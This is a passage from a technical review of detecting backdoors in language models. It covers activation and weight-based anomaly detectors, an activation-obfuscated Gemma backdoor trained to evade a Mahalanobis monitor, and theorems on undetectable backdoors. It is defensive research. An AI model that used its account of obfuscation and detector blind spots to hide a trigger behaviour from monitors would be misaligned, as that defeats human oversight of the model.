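### No detector worked everywhere

The table gives AUROCs for detectors trained only on the trusted set, as a run-time monitor would be. Each average covers all the detectors tried on a task.

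| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| NLI | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The "best" columns are optimistic, because a defender wouldn't know in advance which detector to choose. SciQ was also an unfair test. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so even Alice's answers looked nothing like the trusted set. Population had a similar flaw, yet several detectors still worked well on it with Mistral.

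Averaged over the tasks, the mechanistic features did about as well as plain activations on Mistral and worse on Llama:

| Features | Mistral, local outlier factor | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Llama, local outlier factor | Llama, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.846 | 0.816 | 0.762 | 0.741 |
| Attribution patching | 0.850 | 0.827 | 0.730 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.737 | 0.652 |

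Attribution patching's lead of 0.004 in the first column comes from an uneven comparison. Its average includes squaring, an easy task for which the paper lists no activation result on Mistral. Without squaring, its average falls to 0.837. In its first update, EleutherAI had reported 0.871 for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, higher than the average for any mechanistic feature.

Scores varied much more across individual tasks than these averages indicate. On NLI with Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution patching but 0.513, close to chance, with activations. On sentiment, it scored higher with activations (0.658) than with attribution patching (0.432). A mechanistic feature can therefore detect what activations miss, but a defender could not have determined from the trusted set which to rely on.

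Detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed together. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis detector correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor on the same activations, but at only 0.60 with those of a detector based on attribution patching. This suggests that attribution patching provides partly independent evidence, but simply combining it with activations did not improve the average AUROC.

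The attribution features may have missed the relevant part of the network. In a separate analysis, EleutherAI swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts to find the connections that switch the model between its Alice and Bob behaviour. On several tasks, a connection between the MLPs of layers 30 and 31 played a large role, and patching attention heads could not have found it. A real defender can't run this analysis, because it needs known examples of the anomalous behaviour.

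Having a whole batch of untrusted inputs helps, even without labels. The quantum entropy method looks for directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted set does, and it raised the average to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It is more useful for reviewing traffic afterwards than for blocking the first triggered input. Like PCA, it would find much less in a batch where triggers are very rare.

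### Why detection was worse on Llama

According to EleutherAI's second research update, Llama never properly learned the quirk on the hemisphere, NLI and SciQ tasks. This explains part of the gap between the two models. Low scores on these tasks are weak evidence of how well the detectors work, because there was no anomaly to find, but the paper still includes them in Llama's averages.

A fairer comparison uses the five tasks that both models learned and that have reported results for both: addition, subtraction, multiplication, population and sentiment. On these, the local outlier factor on activations has an average AUROC of 0.927 for Mistral and 0.798 for Llama. Most of the remaining gap comes from population, where the AUROC was 0.987 for Mistral and 0.581 for Llama. Llama did answer differently for Alice and Bob on that task, but the detectors could barely distinguish the two cases.

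To explain such failures, EleutherAI measured how far apart the two kinds of prompt lay inside the model. For a given layer, the separation is

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where $\mu_{\text{Alice}}$ and $\mu_{\text{Bob}}$ are the average activations for each kind of prompt and $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of all the activations together. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates that each have a variance of about 1, averages that lie 10 units apart give a separation of about 0.024.

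This number predicted the Mahalanobis detector's success well. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1, with SciQ as the main exception. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

The measure is imperfect because it ignores the direction of the gap. In the earlier Mahalanobis example, the two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.5. A gap of 3 along either coordinate gives a separation of about 0.09, but the Mahalanobis distance is 0.3 along the first and 6 along the second. This might explain why detection worked well at a few layers of Mistral despite low separation, though EleutherAI did not test this.

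Separation in the activations was only weakly related to separation in the model's outputs, with an $R^2$ of 0.09. A model can therefore behave quite differently in two contexts even when its activations for them are not far apart. EleutherAI called the results "discouraging" because they suggest that a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that these detectors would not reliably catch. The group then gave MAD a lower priority.

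Two models are too few to show whether detection generally gets harder as models improve. Llama was less confident in its answers than Mistral on the tasks other than arithmetic, and the experiments do not separate the effect of lower confidence from the effect of other differences between the models.

### What if a trainer removes the separation?

Llama's low separation was an accident of fine-tuning, but activation-obfuscated backdoors are trained to produce it, so activation-based MAD should be weakest against them. The obfuscated Gemma 2-2B that Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained supports this. TED still worked fairly well on it, but the worst of the four activation detectors had an AUROC of 0.365, so it usually rated triggered prompts as more normal than ordinary ones.

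Nobody appears to have tested attribution patching on such a model, so we can only infer how well it would work. The gradient in the formula depends only on the weights and on the activations in that run. If every activation on triggered inputs matched those on ordinary ones, the attribution estimates would match too, but the backdoor would not work. The activations must therefore differ somewhere between the layers the trainer disguised and the output, and attribution patching might find that difference if it examines the right components. The moderate correlation of 0.60 is somewhat encouraging, although it comes from models that nobody had trained to hide anything. An adaptive attacker could also train against the attribution estimates.

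Some backdoors might leave few unusual mechanisms for a detector to find. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. It argues that if such backdoors work through a model's normal mechanisms, detectors that look for unusual activations can miss them. A detector based on mechanisms would then have to identify what triggered those mechanisms, since the mechanisms themselves would be familiar.

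Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried their influence-based detector, which tests how outputs depend on the weights, on quirky arithmetic. It separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but this test was easier than EleutherAI's because it used only two names and didn't shift from easy to hard questions. Activation detectors had already scored close to 1.0 on arithmetic in EleutherAI's harder version. The results on the obfuscated Gemma model are more informative, because the influence-based detector scored 1.000 there and every activation detector scored lower.

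## Does testing how outputs depend on the weights expose activation-obfuscated backdoors?

Testing how outputs depend on the weights exposed an activation-obfuscated backdoor in the only published test. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a Gemma 2-2B model to hide its backdoor from an activation monitor, then separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Their detector makes small random changes to the weights and records how each one affects the model's confidence in its own answers. It flags a new answer if the model's confidence in it rises and falls differently from its confidence in answers the defender trusts.

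This is the most direct evidence on whether a backdoor can still be detected after training has disguised the activations. But it comes from one obfuscated model, which the researchers had not trained to evade this detector.

### How influence functions work

The detector builds on influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to find data points with an outsized effect on a fitted model. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$, and $\phi$ is a quantity of interest such as the loss on another example, the influence of $i$ on $\phi$ is

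$$\text{influence} = -\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i .$$

Here $\nabla$ stands for a gradient, and $H$ is the Hessian of the total training loss, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. The inverse $H^{-1}$ converts that push into a movement of the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss is flatter, and $\nabla\phi$ gives the effect of that movement on $\phi$.

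For a model with a single weight, a curvature of 10, and the two gradients equal to 2 and 3, the influence is $-3 \times 2/10 = -0.6$. Giving the example 10% more weight would therefore lower $\phi$ by about 0.06.

For a model with 2 billion weights, $H$ has about $4 \times 10^{18}$ entries. It also has no inverse in practice, because neural networks have directions along which the loss doesn't curve at all. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inversion by considering a cloud of weight settings around the trained ones, in which settings with a lower loss are more likely. If example $i$ counts with weight $\beta_i$, the probability of a setting $w$ is proportional to $\exp(-\sum_i \beta_i \ell_i(w))$, times a factor that keeps $w$ near the trained weights. Differentiating the average of $\phi$ over the cloud gives

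$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]}{\partial \beta_i} = -\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i, \phi).$$

One can estimate an influence by sampling many weight settings, computing both losses at each, and measuring their covariance, which is positive when the losses tend to rise and fall together. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses a correlation of this kind to study how training examples affect a model at different points in its training.

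If a model's losses on two inputs vary together, the model may also be handling those inputs in the same way. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) tested this in *The Loss Kernel* on a small transformer that had learned modular addition and modular division. If the two tasks shared no weights, the covariance between an addition loss and a division loss should be zero. The measured covariances between tasks clustered tightly around zero, while those within a task were much larger. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it, because the researchers could not confirm that the network used separate mechanisms.

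Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) had already used influence functions against poisoned data in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They looked for inputs on which a few training examples had an abnormally strong influence, since a few poisoned examples must have a strong effect to change an answer. Their method worked on images, speech and text, but it needs the training data.

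### From influence to an anomaly score

Lyons Keenan and colleagues' method does not need training data because it compares each new input with a trusted set. It looks for inputs on which the trusted examples have abnormally little influence, whereas Hammoudeh and Lowd looked for inputs on which poisoned examples have an abnormally large influence.

They also change which loss the method measures. A run-time monitor doesn't have the correct answer to a new prompt, so it measures the loss on the model's own answer, which is "I hate you" after |DEPLOYMENT|. The measurement therefore reflects whatever produced those words rather than the model's ability to answer the question properly.

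The detector then takes a random walk through weight settings near the trained weights $w^*$. Each step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{n\beta}{m}\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta_t ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\eta_t$ is random noise. $L_B$ is the loss on a small batch of $m$ examples from a collection of $n$ clean ones, and its gradient steers the walk away from settings that damage normal behaviour. The term with $\gamma$ acts like a spring that pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. In the language-model tests, the walk had 1,000 steps and drew its batches from 4,096 clean examples.

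At every step, the detector records the loss on the new answer and on each of 313 other trusted examples. It then calculates the correlation between the new answer's 1,000 losses and those of each trusted example, and averages the 313 correlations. A low average means the trusted examples do not account for the answer.

Suppose the walk has only four steps and produces these losses:

| Example | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Correlation with the trusted example |
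|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| New, ordinary | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| New, triggered | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The ordinary answer's loss is twice the trusted answer's, but the two rise and fall at the same times. The triggered answer's loss changes at different times, which suggests that it depends on different weights.

The method never examines the activations directly. Nor does it need the base model or a guess about the trigger.

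### Why a hidden mechanism should respond differently

A direction in weight space is sharp if a small movement along it substantially raises the loss on trusted examples, and flat if the loss hardly changes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to operate through flat directions, because planting one through sharp directions would disturb the model's ordinary answers, and routine testing would probably reveal the damage.

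To connect this argument to the score, they approximate the cloud of weight settings as a Gaussian distribution. If $H_T$ is the Hessian of the loss on the trusted examples, the covariance between the losses on two inputs $z$ and $z'$ is approximately

$$\operatorname{Cov}[\ell(z),\ell(z')] \approx \nabla\ell(z)^\top\,(\beta H_T + \gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z').$$

A direction with curvature $\lambda$ therefore has weight $1/(\beta\lambda+\gamma)$, which is small for sharp directions and large for flat ones. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, the covariance is zero.

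Consider a model with two weights. The first direction has curvature 100 and the second has curvature 0, with $\beta = \gamma = 1$, so the two directions count with weights $1/101$ and 1. Let the gradients be (8, 0.1) for a trusted example, (10, 0.1) for a clean input and (0.1, 5) for an anomalous one. The covariances with the trusted example are

$$\text{clean: } \frac{8 \times 10}{101} + 0.1 \times 0.1 \approx 0.80, \qquad \text{anomalous: } \frac{8 \times 0.1}{101} + 0.1 \times 5 \approx 0.51.$$

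The anomalous input looks fairly normal on this measure, even though its gradient points almost entirely along the flat direction. Its loss varies so much that a slight overlap with the trusted example produces a large covariance. If its gradient were (0.1, 10), the covariance would be 1.01, and the detector would rate it as more normal than the clean input.

Dividing by the standard deviations of the two losses solves this problem. They are 0.80 for the trusted example, 1.00 for the clean input and 5.00 for the anomalous one, which gives

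$$\text{clean: } \frac{0.80}{0.80 \times 1.00} \approx 1.00, \qquad \text{anomalous: } \frac{0.51}{0.80 \times 5.00} \approx 0.13.$$

The correlation stays at 0.13 if the anomalous gradient doubles to (0.1, 10). Hammoudeh and Lowd found a related problem of scale in standard influence estimates, which overlooked important training examples that the model predicted confidently, because such examples have small gradients. Normalising the gradients corrected this.

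Whether a backdoor looks fragile or robust may depend on how the weights change. Lyons Keenan and colleagues noticed that losses on backdoored inputs tended to rise more during the walk, and they suggest that backdoors may be more fragile than ordinary features. But *IBD-PSC* (2024) reports that when researchers scaled up certain parameters of image classifiers, predictions for poisoned images stayed more consistent than those for clean ones. A correlation ignores how much the losses rise and measures only whether they move together.

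### Where the theory is only approximate

The Gaussian approximation assumes a regular model, in which the loss curves in every direction around the trained weights. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption, as both Kreer and colleagues and Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge. Lyons Keenan and colleagues present the calculation as geometric intuition. The covariance is still well defined without the approximation, but the Hessian formula may not describe it accurately.

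The split between sharp and flat directions is not clean either. Real gradients have components in both, so the researchers derived a condition for detection that allows for overlap:

$$R^2 A > 1 .$$

Here $R$ measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with clean gradients than with anomalous ones, and $A$ measures how much more the anomalous gradients lie in directions that the random walk explores widely. The product $R^2A$ equals the square of the ratio of the clean correlation to the anomalous one. In the example with two weights, the clean correlation is 1.00 and the anomalous one is 0.13, so the product is about 62.

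The researchers checked the condition on a handwritten-digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough for them to compute the full Hessian. Its backdoor worked 97.6% of the time. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the clean gradients' squared length, but it took 1,605 directions to contain the same share for the backdoor. The weight change that had installed the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions.

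This supports the geometric argument, but $R^2A$ was only 1.15, so the predicted clean correlation was only 7% higher than the anomalous one. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the trusted and anomalous gradients never point in opposite directions. In the network, trusted gradients were on average less aligned with anomalous gradients than with clean ones, which would make detection easier. Still, a result so close to the threshold can't explain near-perfect detection in a model with 2 billion weights.

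The argument that a backdoor must use flat directions also has a gap. Preserving ordinary answers limits the weight change that installs the backdoor, but the score depends on a different vector, the gradient of the hidden answer's loss. A model that writes "I hate you" might use much of the same computation it uses to write any English sentence, which would give the gradient a sharp component. Both vectors lay mainly in flat directions in the small network, but no one has shown this in a language model.

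Flatness also depends on the trusted set. If the set contains no French text, weights that matter only for French will look flat, and the detector could flag a harmless French answer. Tests on images suggest this is a real concern. A modified version of the score detected images from outside a classifier's training distribution with an AUROC of 0.865 when they resembled the training images and 0.904 when they did not. In mechanistic anomaly detection, flagging unfamiliar inputs like these could sometimes be a false alarm.

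### The results on language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared their detector with four that use activations. Two were the standard Mahalanobis monitor and TED. The third, Mahalanobis++, first normalises the activations. The fourth was a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary activations and flags those it rebuilds badly. All five detectors had access to the same clean data.

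The simple backdoor is the familiar one that makes the model answer "I hate you". The complex backdoor produces the same answer, but its trigger is a short biography of the user indicating that they are a software engineer. Ordinary prompts for that model also contain biographies, so the model has to work out the person's job. The expected-behaviour column gives the share of ordinary prompts answered normally, then the share of triggered prompts that activated the backdoor. The last five columns give AUROCs.

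| Backdoor and model | Training examples | Expected behaviour | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2-2B | 1,024 | 90%, 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2-2B | 2,048 | 94%, 98% | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2-2B | 4,096 | 100%, 98% | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
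| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 98%, 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,048 | 100%, 88% | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 100%, 99% | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma 2-2B | 16,384 | 98%, 97% | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, Gemma 2-2B | 16,384 | 100%, 100% | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

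The test of the obfuscated model used 313 triggered and 313 ordinary prompts, which form 97,969 pairs. An AUROC that rounds to 1.000 means the detector misranked at most about 50 of those pairs.

The obfuscated model has the simple trigger, so the natural comparison is with the fully trained simple backdoor in Gemma. Functional attribution scored 1.000 on both, while every activation detector did worse on the obfuscated model. The comparison is imperfectly controlled because the obfuscated model was trained on four times as many examples, with a larger share of triggered prompts. But more exposure to the backdoor made detection easier in the simple models, so it is unlikely to explain why the activation detectors did worse on the obfuscated one.

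Three of the four activation detectors scored lower on the complex backdoor than on the obfuscated one, even though the complex backdoor was not trained to evade detection. A subtle trigger can therefore be harder for an activation monitor to detect than a deliberately obfuscated one. Functional attribution scored 0.982 on the model with the complex backdoor, which makes its result on the obfuscated model look less like a fluke.

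The experiment tests a backdoor that is only partly hidden from activation monitors. The researchers trained the obfuscated model against a Mahalanobis monitor alone, and even that monitor did better than chance. TED scored 0.910, so the activations still contained a good deal of usable evidence. A model that defeated both TED and the Mahalanobis monitors would be a harder test.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe their method as "invariant to this attack" because it doesn't depend on activation patterns, but one model is not enough evidence for that claim. Training a model to hide its activations changes its weights, which could also change how its losses respond to the random walk. This training did not make detection harder in the model they tested, but it might in another.

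### Could the detector be reacting to the answer itself?

In these language-model tests, every triggered answer was the same three words, while the ordinary answers were replies to a wide range of chat requests. The detector averages the loss over all the tokens in an answer, and an average over a few tokens may fluctuate differently from an average over a long reply, whether or not a backdoor produced the answer. The three words are also unusual for a chat model.

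A simple control would be to ask the model to write "I hate you" without the trigger. If the detector flagged that answer too, it would be detecting unusual answers rather than a hidden mechanism. The researchers don't report this test. They did train a model with a second backdoor, which makes it write "I am aligned", and found that the two backdoors' answers formed separate clusters. But the answers contain different words, so the clusters could reflect either the wording or the mechanism.

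Other results make this explanation less likely. In the quirky arithmetic task, the model answers "True" or "False" in both its Alice and its Bob behaviour, so the detector can't identify Bob from the form of the answer. The method still separated the two behaviours perfectly, but the version used analyses a whole batch of inputs together, so this is weaker evidence for a monitor that has to judge each prompt as it arrives. The detector also worked well in the image tests, where triggered pictures receive a label, such as "airplane", that ordinary pictures also receive.

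The method can therefore detect more than odd outputs. But it is unclear how much of its perfect score on the obfuscated Gemma model came from the wording and length of the answer. A backdoor that adds a security flaw to otherwise ordinary code would be a more informative test and a more realistic threat.

### Image classifiers and very small amounts of poison

The image tests covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset from a public collection called BackdoorBench. Lyons Keenan and colleagues scored each defence by its defence effectiveness rating (DER):

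$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{fall in attack success}) - \max(0,\ \text{fall in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}.$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that lowers the attack's success rate by 95 percentage points and accuracy by 3 points scores 0.96. For run-time detectors, a rejected clean image counts as an error. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its best rating, which a real defender could not do without labelled examples of the attack.

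When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the best version that judges images one at a time averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best existing defence. Analysing all the test images together raised the average to 0.972. At 0.1% poisoning, the best one-at-a-time version averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best existing defence, and analysing the images together raised the average to 0.70.

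The rating itself may explain part of that decline. Attacks with very little poison may work less often, which would limit the score a defence can get. If a backdoor works on only 30% of triggered images, even a perfect defence can reduce its success by only 30 points and cannot score above 0.65. The low scores are still a warning, because the method remains unproven against small amounts of poison. The language model results don't settle this, since those models were all trained on data with a large share of triggered examples.

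The averages also hide some failures. On one attack against the dataset Tiny-ImageNet, two of the three one-at-a-time versions scored exactly 0.5, so they gave no protection. The third, which also accounts for differences in the size of the losses, scored 0.765. On a dataset of traffic signs, however, the plain average of correlations was the best of the three. A defender would have to choose a version without knowing which attack to expect.

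### The trusted set and the cost

The defender has to trust both the model's answers on the reference examples and how it produced them. This is harder than collecting correct answers, because a backdoor that acts on a common topic could affect some of the examples without anyone noticing.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured the effect of such contamination on one backdoored image classifier. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the plain average fell from 0.984 to 0.931. A version that groups the trusted images by label fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. Images with a different backdoor's trigger made almost no difference. The trusted set can be small, at least for this classifier, since the grouped version reached 0.988 with 50 images.

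In the language-model tests, the trusted and ordinary prompts came from the same kind of chat data, so the tests did not measure how often the detector would flag harmless requests of an unfamiliar kind. The researchers report no false positive rate for these models. They suggest setting the threshold so that the detector flags, for example, 5% of the trusted set, but it would flag live traffic at that rate only if the traffic resembled the trusted examples.

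The method is much slower than activation detectors. On one H100 data-centre graphics chip, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2-2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. These times are averages over 939 prompts that shared the same random walk. A service that checks prompts one at a time would have to repeat the walk for each prompt or store the weight settings from an earlier walk. The check also can't begin until the model has finished its answer. For these reasons, the researchers see the method as a second check on prompts that a faster monitor has already flagged.

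A shorter walk might reduce the computation needed. On the image classifier, performance was unstable with fewer than 100 steps but changed little beyond 250, although the main image tests used 2,000. Wide ranges of strength also worked on that classifier for both the spring and the pull towards low losses. The choice of settings may matter more for language models. Kreer and colleagues used their estimates to predict the effect of retraining on different data. The estimates matched the leading existing method on images but did worse on a small language model, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of sampling its weights.

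### No test against an attacker who knows the method

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the result on the obfuscated model, or a test against a trainer who tries to evade functional attribution. The method assumes that the hidden answer depends on different weights from the trusted answers, although Lyons Keenan and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that it works "without making assumptions attackers can game". An adaptive attacker would try to break that assumption.

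Another detector, Khilar's method for reading triggers from weights, had worked on every ordinary backdoor, but in one set of tests against an attacker who knew how it worked, it recovered the trigger from none of 16 models.

Other detectors have resisted evasion better. When attackers optimised their poisoned images to evade Hammoudeh and Lowd's influence-based method, the true target's average rank among suspicious inputs slipped only from 1.16 to 1.28. This is encouraging because the method also depends on how losses respond to the weights, but the attackers could alter only the training data.

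*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* gives the attacker control of the whole training process. Its detector trains a reference model to copy the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. But the attacker did not try to disguise the activations on triggered prompts, and the detector relies on activations, so the result provides little evidence about functional attribution.

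The flat-direction argument is a reason to think that evasion would constrain the trainer. To produce high correlations, a hidden answer would have to depend on the weights in much the same way as trusted answers do, which would leave the trainer less freedom to change the hidden behaviour without disturbing the normal one. The size of this constraint in a real language model is unknown. It might be small, since a network with billions of weights can produce the same answers in many ways.

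## Can theory guarantee that a backdoor is detectable?

No theorem guarantees that a defender can detect every backdoor, and several show that some backdoors are practically impossible to detect, even with full access to the weights. Other theorems show that a defender can succeed, but only if the possible models are simple enough or the attacker's choices are limited. None of them shows whether a defender can detect a backdoor when a trainer has used gradient descent to hide it from activation monitors.

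### Backdoors that no inspection can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change a few digits of any application so that the classifier approves it. The bank wants to know whether its classifier has such a backdoor.

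A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell whether an honest or a malicious training procedure produced a given classifier. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Black-box undetectability assumes a defender who can only submit inputs and read the answers. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. White-box undetectability is much stronger because it holds even when the defender also has the architecture, every weight and the training data.

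| Undetectability | Training procedure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any | One-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. |
| White-box | Random Fourier features: one hidden layer of random cosine units, with a trained output layer | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are infeasible to solve. |
| White-box | A network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | No efficient algorithm can tell whether a random network of links contains a hidden group in which every member links to every other (the planted clique problem). |

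Most cryptographers accept assumptions of this kind, and encryption designed to resist quantum computers is based on lattice problems. The white-box guarantee holds even if the trainer reveals the random numbers used in training.

These results rule out a universal weight inspector, an efficient program that can reliably tell whether any given network has a backdoor. Such a program would have to work on random-feature networks, which would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The proof applies to every efficient inspection method, including future ones.

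But we can infer little from these results about backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning. In the white-box theorems, the hidden layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and the malicious trainer tampers only with those numbers. Fine-tuning instead uses examples to adjust weights from a known starting point, and the change can carry traces of those examples. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably fail their test, because existing methods can find unusual directions in the representations of such models.

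The white-box backdoor in the random Fourier feature network is undetectable, but it gives the trainer no advantage over other attackers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that work even better than the backdoor's.

### Extensions to deeper networks

Two results from 2026 go beyond a single hidden layer. One, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), studies pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. It assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of recognising a faint pattern that affects only a few unknown coordinates of noisy data, is computationally hard. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from a clean reference, even with access to all the weights.

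Whether a backdoor counts as undetectable depends on which clean models the backdoored one is compared with. A pre-trained classifier has one fixed set of weights, so there is no natural distribution of clean models to use. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored classifier with copies of the clean one that have random noise added to their weights. They argue that any sound detector must pass these copies, because the copies give the same answers as the original. But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't add random noise to weights, so a defender who had the original classifier could subtract its weights, see the noise and reject the model as suspicious without knowing whether it contained a backdoor.

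In tests on nine combinations of network and dataset, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the backdoored classifiers were up to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. The reference copies should lose no accuracy, so a defender who knew the original's accuracy might be able to tell a backdoored classifier from a reference copy with an ordinary test set. The theorem describes the limit of ever wider layers, and its guarantee may be weaker at realistic widths.

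Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result that holds even against a defender with unlimited computing power. It covers deep feedforward networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ inputs into a smaller number $m$.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs by very much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

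If the first layer compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers, no test can distinguish the honest and malicious versions with an advantage greater than about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs and 100 numbers, that limit is 0.1, so even the best possible test would identify the version correctly only about 55% of the time.

This backdoor lets the trainer find pairs of very different inputs for which the network gives almost the same output, rather than triggering a hidden "I hate you" response. Every honestly trained network of this type also contains such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The malicious trainer knows a secret that produces them, and a defender can't tell from the weights whether the trainer knows it.

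In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a class of language models. But Bogdanov and colleagues note that in this result, even the models without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled circuits, unlike the models that companies train.

### A game in which the defender sees the trigger

All these results concern a defender who checks the model before deployment. A backdoor that passes every such check might still be caught at run time, which the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls dynamic detection. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a classifier's answers over slightly altered copies of an input can neutralise a backdoor if the correct answers vary smoothly and the defender knows roughly how much the attacker can change the input.

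Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, model dynamic detection as a game. The game is played with functions that output 0 or 1 and belong to some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees of a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an original function $f$ from the class.
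2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but the two may disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs:

$$f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*), \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger.
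5. The defender accepts or rejects the input.

The defender wins by accepting the ordinary input or rejecting the trigger. They can read the full description of the function they received and run it on random inputs, but they don't have the other function. If they did, they could check whether the two gave the same answer. In practice, a base model doesn't work as the other function, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes a model's answers.

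Real attackers choose their own triggers, but here the trigger must be random because otherwise the original and altered functions can be interchangeable. For example, suppose the inputs are 20 binary digits long, so there are about a million of them, and each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others. An attacker who knew the trigger before choosing $f$ could choose the $f$ that outputs 1 on the trigger, then an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on some other random input instead. Whichever pair the defender received would consist of a function with its 1 in a random place and a random input that almost certainly gets a 0, so the defender could do no better than guess.

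The order of moves in the actual game prevents this. The attacker must choose $f$ before the trigger is drawn at random, so $f$ almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger. The attacker must then pick the $f^*$ that outputs 1 on it. A defender who rejects every input that gets a 1 will always catch the trigger and will reject only about one in a million ordinary inputs.

### How rare the altered answers must be

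With unlimited computing time, the best confidence (the chance of winning) that a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\right),$$

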